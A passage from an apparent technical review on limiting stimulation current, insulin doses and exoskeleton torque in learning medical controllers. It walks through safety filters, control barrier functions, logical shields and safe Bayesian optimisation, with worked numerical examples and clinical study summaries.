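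Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) argue in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* that tolerability typically depends on charge and that sensitivity differs between patients. If so, separate caps on amplitude and duration are a poor match for what a patient can tolerate. Suppose a patient tolerates up to 0.2 microcoulombs per phase, which is 3.3 milliamperes for 60 microseconds or 2.2 milliamperes for 90. Caps of 3.3 milliamperes and 90 microseconds would allow both maxima at once, delivering 0.3 microcoulombs, 50% more than the patient tolerates. The limit should follow a curve of amplitude against duration, and the curve's position has to be determined for each patient.

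Finding out what works for one person can also take many trials. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge give an example in which brain stimulation shortened reaction times by 0.185 standard deviations. By the usual statistical formula, detecting a difference of that size between two settings takes about 460 trials of each. In their simulations, standard Bayesian optimisation often failed to find the best setting when effects were smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, largely because it kept sampling the edges of the permitted range. This would be worrying in a patient, because settings near the edge are the most likely to cause harm if the limit is wrong. The simulations gave the program the true safety boundary, so they don't show how well it would work with an estimated one.

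### Muscles and joints

A stimulated muscle's response can change within a single session. The nervous system normally shares work among muscle fibres by activating them in turn, but electrical pulses tend to activate the same fibres together, so the muscle tires sooner. A policy rewarded for holding a steady force will raise the current as the muscle weakens. If the muscle then rests and recovers, the same current may produce far more force than intended. A current limit set while the muscle is tired would therefore be too high after it recovers.

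After a stroke, one side of the body is usually weaker, and some muscles may be stiff or contract involuntarily. An exoskeleton can limit the torque of its motor, but the load on a joint also includes the torque from the wearer's own muscles. Suppose a motor limited to 20 newton-metres pushes a knee to bend while a spasm pulls it straight. The knee may hardly move, yet the tissues around it carry both forces. The same 20 newton-metres might swing a limp leg too fast. The safe torque limit therefore depends on the leg and can change when a spasm begins.

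### Insulin needs

Insulin sensitivity is how much a given dose of insulin lowers blood glucose. Studies of automatic pumps usually report a related quantity, the insulin requirement, which also depends on food, exercise and the patient's glucose target. *The high hourly overnight variability of insulin requirements* found that 55 adults with type 1 diabetes needed an average of 0.13 units per kilogram of body weight overnight, ranging from 0.04 to 0.28. For a 70-kilogram person, that range is 2.8 to 19.6 units. A pump can enforce a cap in units as reliably as a stimulator enforces a cap on charge, because a unit is the same amount of insulin in everybody. But a cap high enough for the person with the highest requirement would allow seven times what the person with the lowest requirement needs.

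Scaling the cap to each person's usual dose removes much of this difference, but not the variation within a person. In the same study, the hourly requirement had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) above 63% in every participant. *Coming of age*, a review of artificial pancreas research, reports that variation within a person averages about 30% overnight and 20% during waking hours. The hourly figure is probably higher because hourly ups and downs partly cancel over a night.

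The review also reports that insulin requirements can range from one-third to three times the planned dose, even without illness. If a designer sets the cap at three times the planned dose to cover the days of greatest need, the pump could deliver nine times what the patient needs on a day of least need without exceeding it. A lower cap would reduce that danger but leave glucose too high on days when the patient needs more insulin. No fixed cap solves both problems, so the pump must also predict glucose. That prediction depends on the patient's insulin sensitivity, which has changed since the pump last estimated it.

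Daily insulin requirements vary more in some groups than in others. A talk summarised in *Islet cells in human type 1 diabetes*, which drew on more than 2,000 days of data from 114 people, reported a coefficient of variation of up to 46% in children aged one to six and about 36% in teenagers and young adults. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* reports the highest day-to-day variability in adults with type 2 diabetes. It also reports less variability in hospital patients with the disease than in those at home, perhaps because people move and eat less in hospital. A hospital trial could therefore make a dosing policy look safer than it would be at home.

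Insulin needs also change over years. *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements* followed children and adolescents who used automatic pumps from soon after diagnosis, and their requirements more than doubled within 48 months. A dose cap based on the first month would eventually block ordinary treatment. A pump that raised its own cap would have to distinguish a lasting rise in need from a week of large meals. Researchers infer the requirement from what the pump delivered, so a pump that overcorrects will make the requirement look more variable than it is.

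### Two controllers for walking

Brain stimulation often calms tremor and stiffness but leaves patients unsteady on their feet. Two studies published in *Nature Medicine* on 15 June 2026 tried to improve walking by adjusting the current as the patient moved. They show that patients can differ both in the signal a controller reads and in how they respond to its commands.

In San Francisco, Doris Wang's group treated five people with Parkinson's disease, using electrodes in the globus pallidus and over areas of the cortex involved in movement. The implant had to detect the swing of one leg and change the stimulation on the opposite side of the brain within a fraction of a second. In a podcast interview, Stimulating Brains *#82*, Wang says the best signals often occupied very narrow frequency bands and differed from person to person. One participant's left pallidum gave a useful signal at 43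 to 45 cycles per second, while in another case the best band was 11 to 13 cycles per second in the motor cortex. Her group chose a separate signal for each hemisphere.

She told NeurologyLive's *Step by Step* (2026) that signals linked to steps appeared across participants, but in different frequency bands and locations. In New Atlas' *Brain pacemaker could help Parkinson's patients walk again*, she says a single signal is unlikely to work for everyone. But another San Francisco study, described by ScienceBlog, found one shared feature, lower beta activity in the pallidum while the opposite leg was bearing weight. Data from other patients might therefore give a controller a reasonable starting point, even if it still needs tuning for each person.

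The researchers limited the amplitude to the patient's ordinary clinical setting or half of it, for example 4 or 2 milliamperes, so the controller could never send more current than the patient already received in normal treatment. Participants didn't feel the rapid switching. Wang suggests this was because the current never stopped completely, and perhaps because the pallidum is less sensitive than the subthalamic nucleus. A device in the subthalamic nucleus might need a separate limit on how fast the current changes.

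In the laboratory, participants' steps became more even, but walking speed improved in one patient and worsened in another. Three people then compared ordinary stimulation with two adaptive settings at home, without knowing which they were receiving. *Neurotech has a timing problem* (BCI, Decoded, 2026), a newsletter article about both studies, says that each setting was tested for 8 to 10 days and that the reported drop in falls came from patients' own diaries. Two of the three clearly preferred adaptive stimulation. The third walked better by the study's measures, which would have been a success under a reward based only on gait, but she had less control of her tremor, her main complaint.

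The Parkinson's Foundation's *Two New Studies Show Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation May Improve Walking* reports that neither study reported negative events. But BCI, Decoded notes that the methods of the San Francisco study describe brief side effects when the team tried candidate settings, which stopped when it restored the clinical settings. This testing was a form of exploration in which people chose the commands, and it caused side effects even under close supervision.

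The Lausanne controller worked on a slower timescale. It used signals from the subthalamic nucleus to recognise activities such as sitting, standing and walking, and selected a stimulation amplitude for each. Stimulating Brains' *#83*, an interview with the Lausanne researcher Eduardo Moraud, reports that 35 people took part in the recordings and four in the test of treatment. EPFL's *When brain stimulation learns to walk with you* refers to data from 40 patients, but the Parkinson's Foundation mentions six participants.

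Some of the Lausanne participants walked better with more stimulation and others with less. One likely reason is that they had different walking problems. Wang says that short, stiff steps often improve with ordinary stimulation, while a leg that drags because of abnormal muscle contractions responds less predictably. One Lausanne participant told EPFL that his legs used to feel heavy or sometimes move uncontrollably. Heavy legs can be a sign of too little stimulation and uncontrolled movement a sign of too much, so whether a patient needs more or less may depend on their everyday setting. Four people are too few to test this explanation. But if the direction of the effect varies between patients, a policy trained on an average patient could make some people walk worse, and capping the current would not protect a patient who needs more.

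Medication and stimulation also change the signal the controller reads. Levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, tends to lower beta activity, as do stimulation and movement. A controller that uses low beta activity as a sign of walking could therefore change the current after a dose of levodopa, even though the patient is sitting down. Stimulation also adds electrical interference to the recording. Wang thinks this is partly why her group often got a clearer signal from the cortex, which is further from the stimulating contacts, than from the pallidum.

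According to the Parkinson's Foundation, the Lausanne system kept recognising activities as levodopa took effect and wore off. But BCI, Decoded reports that the part that dealt with medication helped researchers choose settings and did not run on its own inside the implant, which followed simple thresholds in a restricted frequency band. Tests outside the laboratory lasted 32 to 68 minutes with researchers present. This was too short to follow most patients from one dose to the next, so the tests are weak evidence that the implant could cope with a whole day of medication.

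According to these accounts, neither controller explored by reinforcement learning. The San Francisco group fitted a linear classifier to each person's recordings and adjusted it by hand before the implant used it. BCI, Decoded lists fixed decoders and unstable signals among the limitations the Lausanne researchers acknowledge. Fixed rules are easier to check than a policy that keeps changing, but someone has to refit them when the patient's signals drift.

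Fitting a controller to a patient is slow. BCI, Decoded reports that the San Francisco group needed an average of 6.4 visits of about five hours each, or 32 hours per patient, for a controller that switched between two levels of current. That is at least four times the testing that Gao and colleagues did on each patient. A policy that also chose the frequency, pulse duration and contact would have far more combinations to try, and some of its early results could be out of date before it finished.

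## What can be proved about filtering commands

For some safety filters, engineers can prove that a limit will hold whatever the policy has learned. A proof covers commands that nobody has tried, which no experiment on animals or patients can do. But it applies only to bodies that meet its assumptions, and it can't show that a particular patient's body meets them. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on simulated vehicles and on robots, and those tests don't show it either.

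### Clipping and projection

The simplest filter replaces any command above the ceiling with the ceiling itself. If *u* is the proposed command and *v* the command sent,

*v* = min(*u*, *u*ₘₐₓ).

A charge limit *Q* requires *I* × *T* ≤ *Q*, where *I* is the current and *T* is the duration. Suppose the policy proposes 6 milliamperes for 450 microseconds, or 2.7 microcoulombs, on a contact limited to 1.8 microcoulombs. The filter can keep the duration and cut the current to *Q*/*T*, which is 4 milliamperes.

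Projection is a more general method that sends the permitted command closest to the proposal. For a charge limit, the closest command is not always unique, because the boundary *I* × *T* = *Q* is a curve that bends towards the origin. If the proposed charge is more than four times *Q*, two commands can be equally close. Measuring distance between logarithms removes the ambiguity, because the limit becomes a straight line, log *I* + log *T* ≤ log *Q*. In the example, this projection multiplies both the current and the duration by √(1.8/2.7), or 0.82, and sends 4.9 milliamperes for 367 microseconds.

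Both corrections deliver 1.8 microcoulombs, but with a chronaxie of 70 microseconds, the projected pulse is about 19% stronger relative to the fibre's threshold than the pulse with the reduced current. A designer who worries about side effects as well as tissue damage might therefore prefer to reduce only the current.

With either correction, every command respects the limit at every step, even if the policy has learned nothing or has a fault. The proof needs no model of the body, only the assumptions that the filter calculates correctly and that the hardware delivers what the filter sends. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) divides constraints into explicit ones, which a program can evaluate from a formula, and implicit ones, such as a limit on the probability of a crash. Command limits are explicit, while body-state limits are usually implicit.

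The same reasoning covers limits on a total, such as a cap on the daily dose. Such a cap fits one of the formulations Wachi and colleagues set out, in which the threshold can change from step to step. If the cap is 40 units and the pump has already given 37, the limit on the next dose is 3 units.

### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process doesn't need a formula for the cost, because the learner estimates the cost from experience. It solves the problem

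maximise *J*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *b*,

where π is the policy, *J* its expected total reward, *C* its expected total cost and *b* the budget. The weight λ that training puts on cost, described earlier, is a Lagrange multiplier. The program updates it after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*C*(π) − *b*)).

The number η sets how fast λ changes. If training converges, λ settles at a value that holds the cost at its budget, or at zero if the best policy already stays within budget. Constrained policy optimisation instead limits how far the policy can move in one update and searches within that range for the update that most improves reward while keeping the estimated cost within budget.

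Both methods control only an average over many runs, and only once the learner's estimates are accurate. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that changes in the multiplier can make training unstable, and that feedback about safety becomes sparse as violations become rare. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) write in *Safety Filtering While Training* that some of these methods may have to break the constraint to learn it, and therefore consider them unsuitable for training directly on physical systems.

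In theory, setting the budget to zero would turn the average into a hard limit, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. But no finite record can confirm that the true average is zero. A thousand independent steps without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.3%. Gu and colleagues also warn that a zero budget can lead to very poor rewards.

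### Correcting the command one step ahead

To protect the body at each step, a filter has to predict what a command will do. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use the simplest useful prediction, a straight line. If *c* is the part of the next measurement that doesn't depend on the command, *g* the effect of one unit of command and *L* the limit, the filter requires

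*c* + *gu* ≤ *L*.

When the proposal fails this test, the filter sends

*v* = *u* − *g* × (*c* + *gu* − *L*) / *g*².

With several commands at once, *g* becomes a list of numbers and *g*² is its squared length. The formula then makes the smallest change that brings the proposal to the boundary. The calculation takes a few multiplications, which suits an implant with a small battery. It is exact when only one limit is at risk. If two are at risk, correcting for one can leave the other violated.

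For example, a stimulated muscle is producing 20 newtons, the limit is 40, and in the model each additional milliampere adds 2 newtons. The policy proposes 14 more milliamperes, for a predicted force of 48 newtons, which is 8 over the limit. The filter subtracts 2 × 8/4 = 4 milliamperes and sends 10 more instead of 14. If the model is right, the force rises to exactly 40 newtons.

In a patient whose muscle adds 3 newtons per milliampere, the same 10 milliamperes raise the force to 50 newtons, a quarter above the limit. The filter's log would still show that the command passed, because the gain (the number of newtons per milliampere) was wrong but the filter's arithmetic was correct.

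The designer can plan for the largest plausible gain instead. If that is 3 newtons per milliampere, the filter allows 20/3, or 6.7 milliamperes, and both patients stay within the limit. The patient with a gain of 2 now reaches only 33 newtons and loses a third of the extra force, which might be enough to make them drop a cup.

| Gain the filter assumes (N/mA) | Extra current allowed (mA) | Force if the true gain is 1 | Force if it is 2 | Force if it is 3 |
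|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 30 N | 40 N | 50 N |
| 3 | 6.7 | 27 N | 33 N | 40 N |
| 6 | 3.3 | 23 N | 27 N | 30 N |

To cover more patients with a single filter, its designer must choose a bound further down the table, which restricts the patients with the weakest response most. The bound must also hold throughout each patient's day, because a muscle with a gain of 2 when tired may have a gain of 3 after a rest.

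### Why the filter needs prior knowledge

A filter that starts with no assumptions about the gain cannot discover it safely. Suppose a filter must keep every possible patient below 40 newtons, and it permits a first current of 0.1 milliamperes. A patient with a gain of 450 newtons per milliampere would reach 45 newtons. Before the first pulse, the filter has the same readings from this patient as from an ordinary one, so it has to send both the same command. For any current above zero, some possible patient would exceed the limit, so the filter can safely permit only zero, which gives it no information about the gain.

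No human muscle has a gain of 250. But ruling out a patient with that gain relies on prior knowledge, and a designer has to decide which gains are absurd and which are merely rare.

Measurements still have to be combined with assumptions. A harmless response to 1 milliampere is evidence about 2 milliamperes only if something connects the two, such as a bound on how steeply the response can rise. *ActSafe* (2024), an algorithm for safe exploration, uses such a bound in its proof. Its guarantee holds if the system's behaviour belongs to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions in which a mathematical measure of size limits how wildly each one can vary. Safe Bayesian optimisation, which explores a patient's limit in small steps, depends on a similar assumption. Such assumptions call for caution in the hippocampus, where stimulation can set off afterdischarges that begin abruptly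 above a threshold, and responses below that threshold may not reveal it.

Other methods that learn a model of the system have a similar need. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that these methods generally require a rough model, an initial set of safe states and a backup controller before learning begins. Even then, they usually guarantee safety only with high probability, which is weaker than a hard limit.

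### Delayed effects

A filter with the right gain can still fail if it checks only one step ahead. Hao and colleagues distinguish states that satisfy the constraints now from states that will continue to satisfy them. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop satisfies the constraints now but will not continue to, and the same is true of a person with too much insulin under the skin.

Suppose glucose is 8 millimoles per litre, the lower limit is 3, and one unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 2, but only 1% of that fall happens in the first five minutes. A one-step check predicts that glucose will be 7.98 after a one-unit dose, so it allows the dose. Five minutes later glucose has hardly moved, so the check allows another unit. After an hour the pump has given 12 units, enough to lower glucose by 24 from a starting level of 8. By the time a check fails, the pump can only stop infusing,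 and most of the insulin already given has yet to act.

The remedy is to count the insulin that the pump has given but that has not yet acted. If *B* is that amount, *G* the current glucose and *S* the eventual fall per unit, the filter can require

*G* − *S*(*B* + *u*) ≥ 3.

In the example this gives *B* + *u* ≤ 2.5, so the pump could give two units and then half a unit before it had to wait. Food aside, this check does bound the final glucose level, but only if *S* is correct. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 3 today, 2.5 units will take it from 8 to 0.5. Looking further ahead deals with the delay but doesn't solve the problem of the unknown gain.

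### Shields built from logical rules

Some limits concern sequences of events. The epilepsy stimulator described earlier delivers at most five treatments in a row and then waits for its detector to reset. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, an engineer could write this as

G(*n* = 5 → not *treat*),

where *n* counts the treatments since the last reset and G means "always". Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, generate a filter automatically from such a rule and call it a shield. They place it either before the policy, where it lists the safe commands to choose from, or after the policy, where it corrects a command only if that command would break the rule.

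The program first turns the rule into a safety automaton, a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another. The stimulator's rule needs six safe states, one for each treatment count from 0 to 5, and one unsafe state, which a sixth treatment would lead to. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines the automaton so that no event leads from an unsafe state back to a safe one, because a later safe step can't undo a violation. The program then searches for a way to stay in the safe states whatever the surroundings do. If it finds one, the policy and the shield together never violate the rule, according to *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

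The search can also fail, and it is useful to find this out before a patient is involved. For example, a designer might add a second rule that the patient must never go more than ten minutes without a treatment. If the detector can take longer than ten minutes to reset, no shield can satisfy both rules, and the designer has to decide which one to relax.

For the stimulator, the proof is as strong as the one for clipping, because the device counts its own treatments. For a body-state limit such as low glucose, an engineer must divide glucose into a finite number of ranges and list every range that could follow each dose. The guarantee "whatever the surroundings do" then covers only the outcomes on that list. If the list leaves out a sudden fall during exercise, the shield may allow a dose that becomes dangerous when the patient goes for a run.

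### Barrier functions

Control barrier functions restrict how quickly the body may approach a limit. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the muscle, *h* can simply be the remaining margin, 40 newtons minus the current force. In the version for controllers that act in steps, the filter permits a command only if

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × *h*(current state),

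with α between 0 and 1. The margin can shrink by at most a fraction α in one step, so it never becomes negative.

With α at 0.25 and a margin of 20 newtons, the filter lets the force rise by 5 newtons, which allows 2.5 milliamperes. The next margin is 15 newtons, which allows 1.9 milliamperes, and the force gradually approaches 40 newtons. With α at 1, the filter is the same as the one-step correction.

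The slower approach makes an error in the gain less dangerous. If the true gain is 3 and the filter assumes 2, each step uses up 37.5% of the margin instead of 25%. The force goes from 20 to 27.5 and then to 32.2, and it never crosses 40. In general, this filter tolerates a true gain of up to 1/α times the assumed one, which is 8 newtons per milliampere here. But the patient in the original example now needs several steps to approach a force that the one-step filter permitted in one step.

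That tolerance depends on fresh measurements. If force took five steps to appear, the filter would calculate the full margin of 20 newtons and add 2.5 milliamperes at each of those steps. Even with the correct gain of 2, the force would reach 45 newtons. A designer can build the delay into *h*, but then needs a model of the delay.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues list further drawbacks. Finding a suitable *h* requires knowledge of the system or recorded data, and the condition may require a command that the device cannot give. For example, when glucose is falling too fast, the filter may need to remove insulin from the body, but the smallest dose an insulin pump can deliver is zero.

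### Predictive filters and the backup plan

A predictive safety filter handles delay and the device's own limits together, by planning several steps ahead. Before it passes on a command, it looks for a complete plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write the problem roughly as follows. Choose commands *v*₀, *v*₁, …, *v*_{*H*−1} to minimise ‖*u* − *v*₀‖² such that

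- every *v*ᵢ respects the command limits;
- every state the body might be in after *i* steps respects the body-state limits;
- every state it might be in after *H* steps lies in a terminal set, where a known backup controller can keep it for ever.

The filter sends only *v*₀ and then plans again. The designer supplies a model and a set *W* of possible errors, and the states the system "might be in" are all those that the errors allow. The filter tracks every one of them. If the muscle's gain could be anywhere from 1 to 3, 10 milliamperes could produce any force from 30 to 50 newtons, so the filter rejects that command and chooses 6.7 milliamperes.

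The proof is by induction. If the filter had a valid plan at the previous step, the rest of that plan is still valid now, and the backup controller can extend it by one step. So if a valid plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, and the filter can fall back on it whenever the policy proposes an unacceptable command. This is the strongest of the guarantees here, but it holds only if the true error stays inside *W* and a suitable terminal set exists.

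Robots often have an obvious terminal set. For example, the simulated car that Oh and colleagues used is safe once it has stopped. Stopping is less reliably safe when a device is attached to a person. Insulin stays in the body after the pump stops, so the terminal set contains only states in which glucose would stay high enough with the pump off. An exoskeleton that cuts its torque halfway through a step may make its wearer fall, and a patient under anaesthesia may wake if the infusion ends. Each device needs its own backup plan, and someone has to show that the plan works for the particular patient.

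The set *W* is just as hard to obtain. For a simulated drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the model's error by starting from random states and giving random commands. Nobody could do this with a patient, because random commands near the limit are the danger the filter exists to prevent. For their real drone, the largest error was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so they planned for 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. That was sensible for a drone, but some errors measured before the filter was switched on were already larger than this bound, which violates the proof's assumption.

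They also softened the body-state limits (here the drone's position, speed and angle) so that the filter could always find an answer, and penalised it for exceeding them. In the simulated tests, 0.22% of training steps broke the original limits, which would mean about four violations an hour at one command every two seconds. A designer who wants a hard limit has to keep the limits strict and decide what the device should do when no valid plan exists.

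### Whether to filter during training

A filter changes what the policy experiences, and researchers disagree about whether it should be present while the policy learns. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) argue against training with clipping, a common kind of filter. They trained policies in a simulator to insert pegs and screw legs onto a table, then used them on a real robot arm. They enforced the torque limit only on the real arm because they found that torque clipping during training distorted the relation between the policy's actions and the arm's motion. They also report that clipping the policy's actions to force smaller movements could make training collapse, but that gradually shrinking the range of movement once the policy was succeeding worked. They give no figures for either problem with clipping.

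Clipping can interfere with learning, as the muscle example shows. If the ceiling is 10 milliamperes, proposals of 12, 14 and 20 all produce the same 10 milliamperes and the same reward. Suppose the best current is 8. A policy that proposes 14 gets no more reward for proposing 13, so nothing in the reward moves it toward 8. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this merging of different proposals action aliasing. If the programmer treats the filter as part of the policy, the learning signal through it can drop to zero. If the programmer treats it as part of the environment, the network that predicts rewards has to learn the filter's effect indirectly.

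Oh and colleagues prove a theorem that supports filtering during training. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so proposing *u* in state *s* has the consequences of the filtered command. If a policy becomes optimal in this filtered environment and keeps the same filter after training, it performs as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the limit.

The theorem requires a perfect filter, one that blocks a command only if it could take the system to a state from which safety is no longer certain. It also requires training to start from safe states and the system's behaviour to stay the same over time. Fatigue and changing insulin sensitivity break the last condition. Perfect filters are also impractical for most systems, because the standard exact calculation is feasible only up to about six continuous state variables. Oh and colleagues used learned approximations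 in their tests, in which a simulated car had to reach a goal or drive in a circle without leaving a walled area. One filter, which simulated braking before it accepted each command, allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Another relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than constrained policy optimisation did. Both matched or exceeded the final rewards of the unfiltered policies.

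A result about long-run behavior may not help a patient, because testing time is limited. The car trained for 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on the other. At one command every two seconds, 100,000 steps would take about 56 hours, whereas Gao and colleagues tested each patient for five to eight hours.

The drone experiments compare the two choices more directly. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies in a simulator to follow a figure-of-eight, some with the filter and some without, and then tested each policy with and without it. The best possible score was 250.

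| Training | Steps that broke a limit in training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, small penalty for corrections | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, larger penalty for corrections | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |

Adding the filter only at deployment lowered the first policy's score by about a tenth, partly because the policy kept pushing against the limit and made the drone's motion jerky. Training with the filter avoided this, but the score was only 2% higher than the best unfiltered policy's, well within the variation between runs. The difference in violations was much larger, even allowing for a flight path that deliberately ran outside the permitted area. The policy in the third row had come to rely on the filter, and its score collapsed when the researchers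 removed it.

The penalty for corrections can also avoid the problem of flat rewards. The program subtracts α‖*u* − *v*‖² from the reward, where α is now the weight of the penalty. If the filter cuts a proposal of 14 milliamperes to 10, the penalty is 16α, but for a proposal of 13 it is 9α, so the reward again favours proposals closer to the permitted range. Yin and colleagues may have had a harder version of the problem. Their policy chose a movement ten times a second, and a separate controller turned it into torques 500 times a second, so clipping could happen up to fifty times between decisions.

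A designer can often avoid clipping by building the command limit into the policy's output, as Carter and colleagues did for amplitude and frequency. For a charge limit *Q*, the policy can output a duration *T* and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1, and the device can calculate the current as *qQ*/*T*. Every output then keeps the charge within the limit, and a small change in the output always changes the pulse.

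Training without the filter is an option only in a simulator. When a policy learns on a person, every command has to pass through the filter, so the policy learns from the effects of filtered commands. Moving a policy from one patient to another can also change the filter. A policy trained with a ceiling of 10 milliamperes may be used on a patient whose ceiling is 6.7, and the drone results suggest that it could perform poorly there even though every command is within the limit. Its designer could vary the ceiling during simulated training and give the policy the current ceiling as an input.

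## What can be proved about learning a patient's limit by small steps

A safety filter needs to know how strongly a patient responds, but nobody knows in advance what current will cause a particular person pain. Safe Bayesian optimisation can find such a limit by moving outwards from settings known to be safe. Its proofs guarantee only with high probability that a body-state limit, such as comfort staying above a threshold, will be respected, so even a perfect implementation doesn't enforce a hard limit.

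### Predicting the response to an untried setting

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the response as an unknown curve and assumes that similar settings have similar effects. For every setting, tried or untried, it gives a prediction and a standard deviation that measures its uncertainty. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, explain that a formula called the kernel encodes how smooth the curve is and how fast it can change. One number in the kernel, the length scale, determines how far from the tested setting a measurement is still informative.

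For example, take a common bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 1 milliampere. One exact comfort rating at 2 milliamperes cuts the standard deviation at 2.5 milliamperes by about half, but at 4 milliamperes by less than 1%. If the right length scale for this patient is 0.5 milliamperes, the same rating should cut the standard deviation at 2.5 milliamperes by only a fifth. A length scale that is too long therefore makes the standard deviation too small at untested settings.

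The program turns each prediction into a confidence interval that extends β standard deviations above and below the prediction. The factor β is the main safety control. A larger β lowers the bottom of the interval, so the program admits fewer settings.

### How the safe set grows

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the algorithm SafeOpt and gave patient comfort as an example of something it could protect. SafeOpt needs a starting set of safe settings, a threshold *h*, and a Lipschitz constant *L*, which is the steepest slope that the response can have. If ℓ(*x*) is the lower end of the confidence interval at a safe setting *x*, the program admits another setting *x*′ when

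ℓ(*x*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

Suppose a patient rates comfort from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. At 2 milliamperes the lower bound on comfort is 0.8, and the designer assumes that comfort falls by at most 0.2 per milliampere. The current must then rise by at least 1.5 milliamperes before comfort falls to the threshold, so the program allows settings up to 3.5 milliamperes. If this patient's comfort actually falls by 0.4 per milliampere, it may be only 0.2 at that setting. If the designer had assumed a rate of 0.4, the program would have stopped at 2.75 milliamperes.

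The program next chooses which admitted setting to try. Some are expanders, meaning that a good result there could bring new settings into the safe set. Others might be the best treatment. SafeOpt tries whichever setting in these two groups has the widest confidence interval. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the most uncertain settings typically lie on the boundary of the safe set, so early trials tend to go there.

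The steps are therefore not always small. In the example, the program could go straight from 2 to 3.5 milliamperes, and the patient with the steeper slope would be in pain on the first new trial. A trial at 2.5 milliamperes would have shown that the assumed slope was wrong, because comfort could have fallen to 0.6, and that slope allowed nothing below 0.7. A designer can force such intermediate trials by capping each increase in current, a command limit that needs no model of the patient. The cap gives less protection against a response that begins abruptly.

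*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which separates the two goals. In the first stage, the program tries only expanders, always choosing the most uncertain one, until the uncertainty at all of them falls below a tolerance ε or the stage's allotted trials run out. In the second stage, it looks for the most beneficial setting inside the safe set. A clinician can then ask only about comfort in the first stage and measure the benefit later. SafeOpt, by contrast, compares uncertainty about comfort directly with uncertainty about benefit, which makes little sense if comfort is a rating and benefit is grip force.

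### StageOpt's two theorems

The first theorem applies when the program calculates the width factor at trial *t* as

β*ₜ* = *B* + σ√(2(γ*ₜ*₋₁ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

*B* is an upper bound on the norm of the comfort curve, which limits how much the curve can vary. σ is the noise in the ratings, and γ*ₜ*₋₁ is the most information that *t* − 1 trials could give about the curve. The designer chooses δ, the acceptable probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, comfort is at or above the threshold at every setting the program tries, and after enough trials the program finds, to within ε, the whole region it could show to be safe from its starting point. The probability δ covers the entire run, whereas the earlier examples used a probability for each step.

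The proof of safety assumes that the true curve lies inside its confidence interval at every setting and every trial. The lower bound then never overstates comfort, and the Lipschitz rule can't admit an unsafe setting. The proof of full expansion also uses the fact that repeated trials shrink the uncertainty at the expanders. Eventually the safe set either grows or already contains every setting the program could show to be safe.

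Under the second theorem, the second stage finds, after enough trials, a setting whose benefit is within a chosen tolerance ζ of the best in the safe region, again with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires setting β by the same formula, applied to the benefit curve. A smaller ζ requires more trials.

In an example with invented but reasonable numbers, *B* affects β the most. With *B* at 1, σ at 0.1, γ at 3 and δ at 0.05, β is 1.37. Cutting δ to 0.001 raises β only to 1.47, while doubling *B* raises it to 2.37. A designer can therefore demand a failure probability fifty times smaller with only a small increase in β, but that probability is meaningless if *B* is wrong.

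The number of trials in the first theorem is less useful. It is the smallest *t* for which

*t* / (β*ₜ*²γ) ≥ *C*(*N* + 1)/ε²,

where *N* is the number of reachable settings and *C* is 8/log(1 + 1/σ²). For 20 reachable settings, a tolerance of 0.1 and the numbers above, this gives more than 20,000 trials, even if γ stays at 3. That is a worst case, and real searches can finish much sooner, but it means that the theorem cannot tell a clinician how many sessions to book.

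### When a body breaks the assumptions

The proofs assume that the designer knows how smooth the response is. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that a wrong Lipschitz constant can make the search too cautious or allow unsafe settings. In practice they drop the constant and admit any setting whose lower confidence bound is above the threshold, a modification the StageOpt paper also describes. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that this version is still safe with probability 1 − δ, but the proof depends entirely on the kernel and on *B*.

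Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that *B* is very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge. To the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had instead used a rule of thumb for the intervals, and so had lost the theoretical guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues used an interval of two standard deviations to tune a drone. They acknowledge that a constant width roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole run. If every trial took place exactly where the lower bound meets the threshold, and errors were independent, each would have a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and a hundred trials would have a 90% chance of including at least one unsafe setting. This estimate is pessimistic because most trials have more margin, but the practical version can still be much weaker than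 the one with the guarantee.

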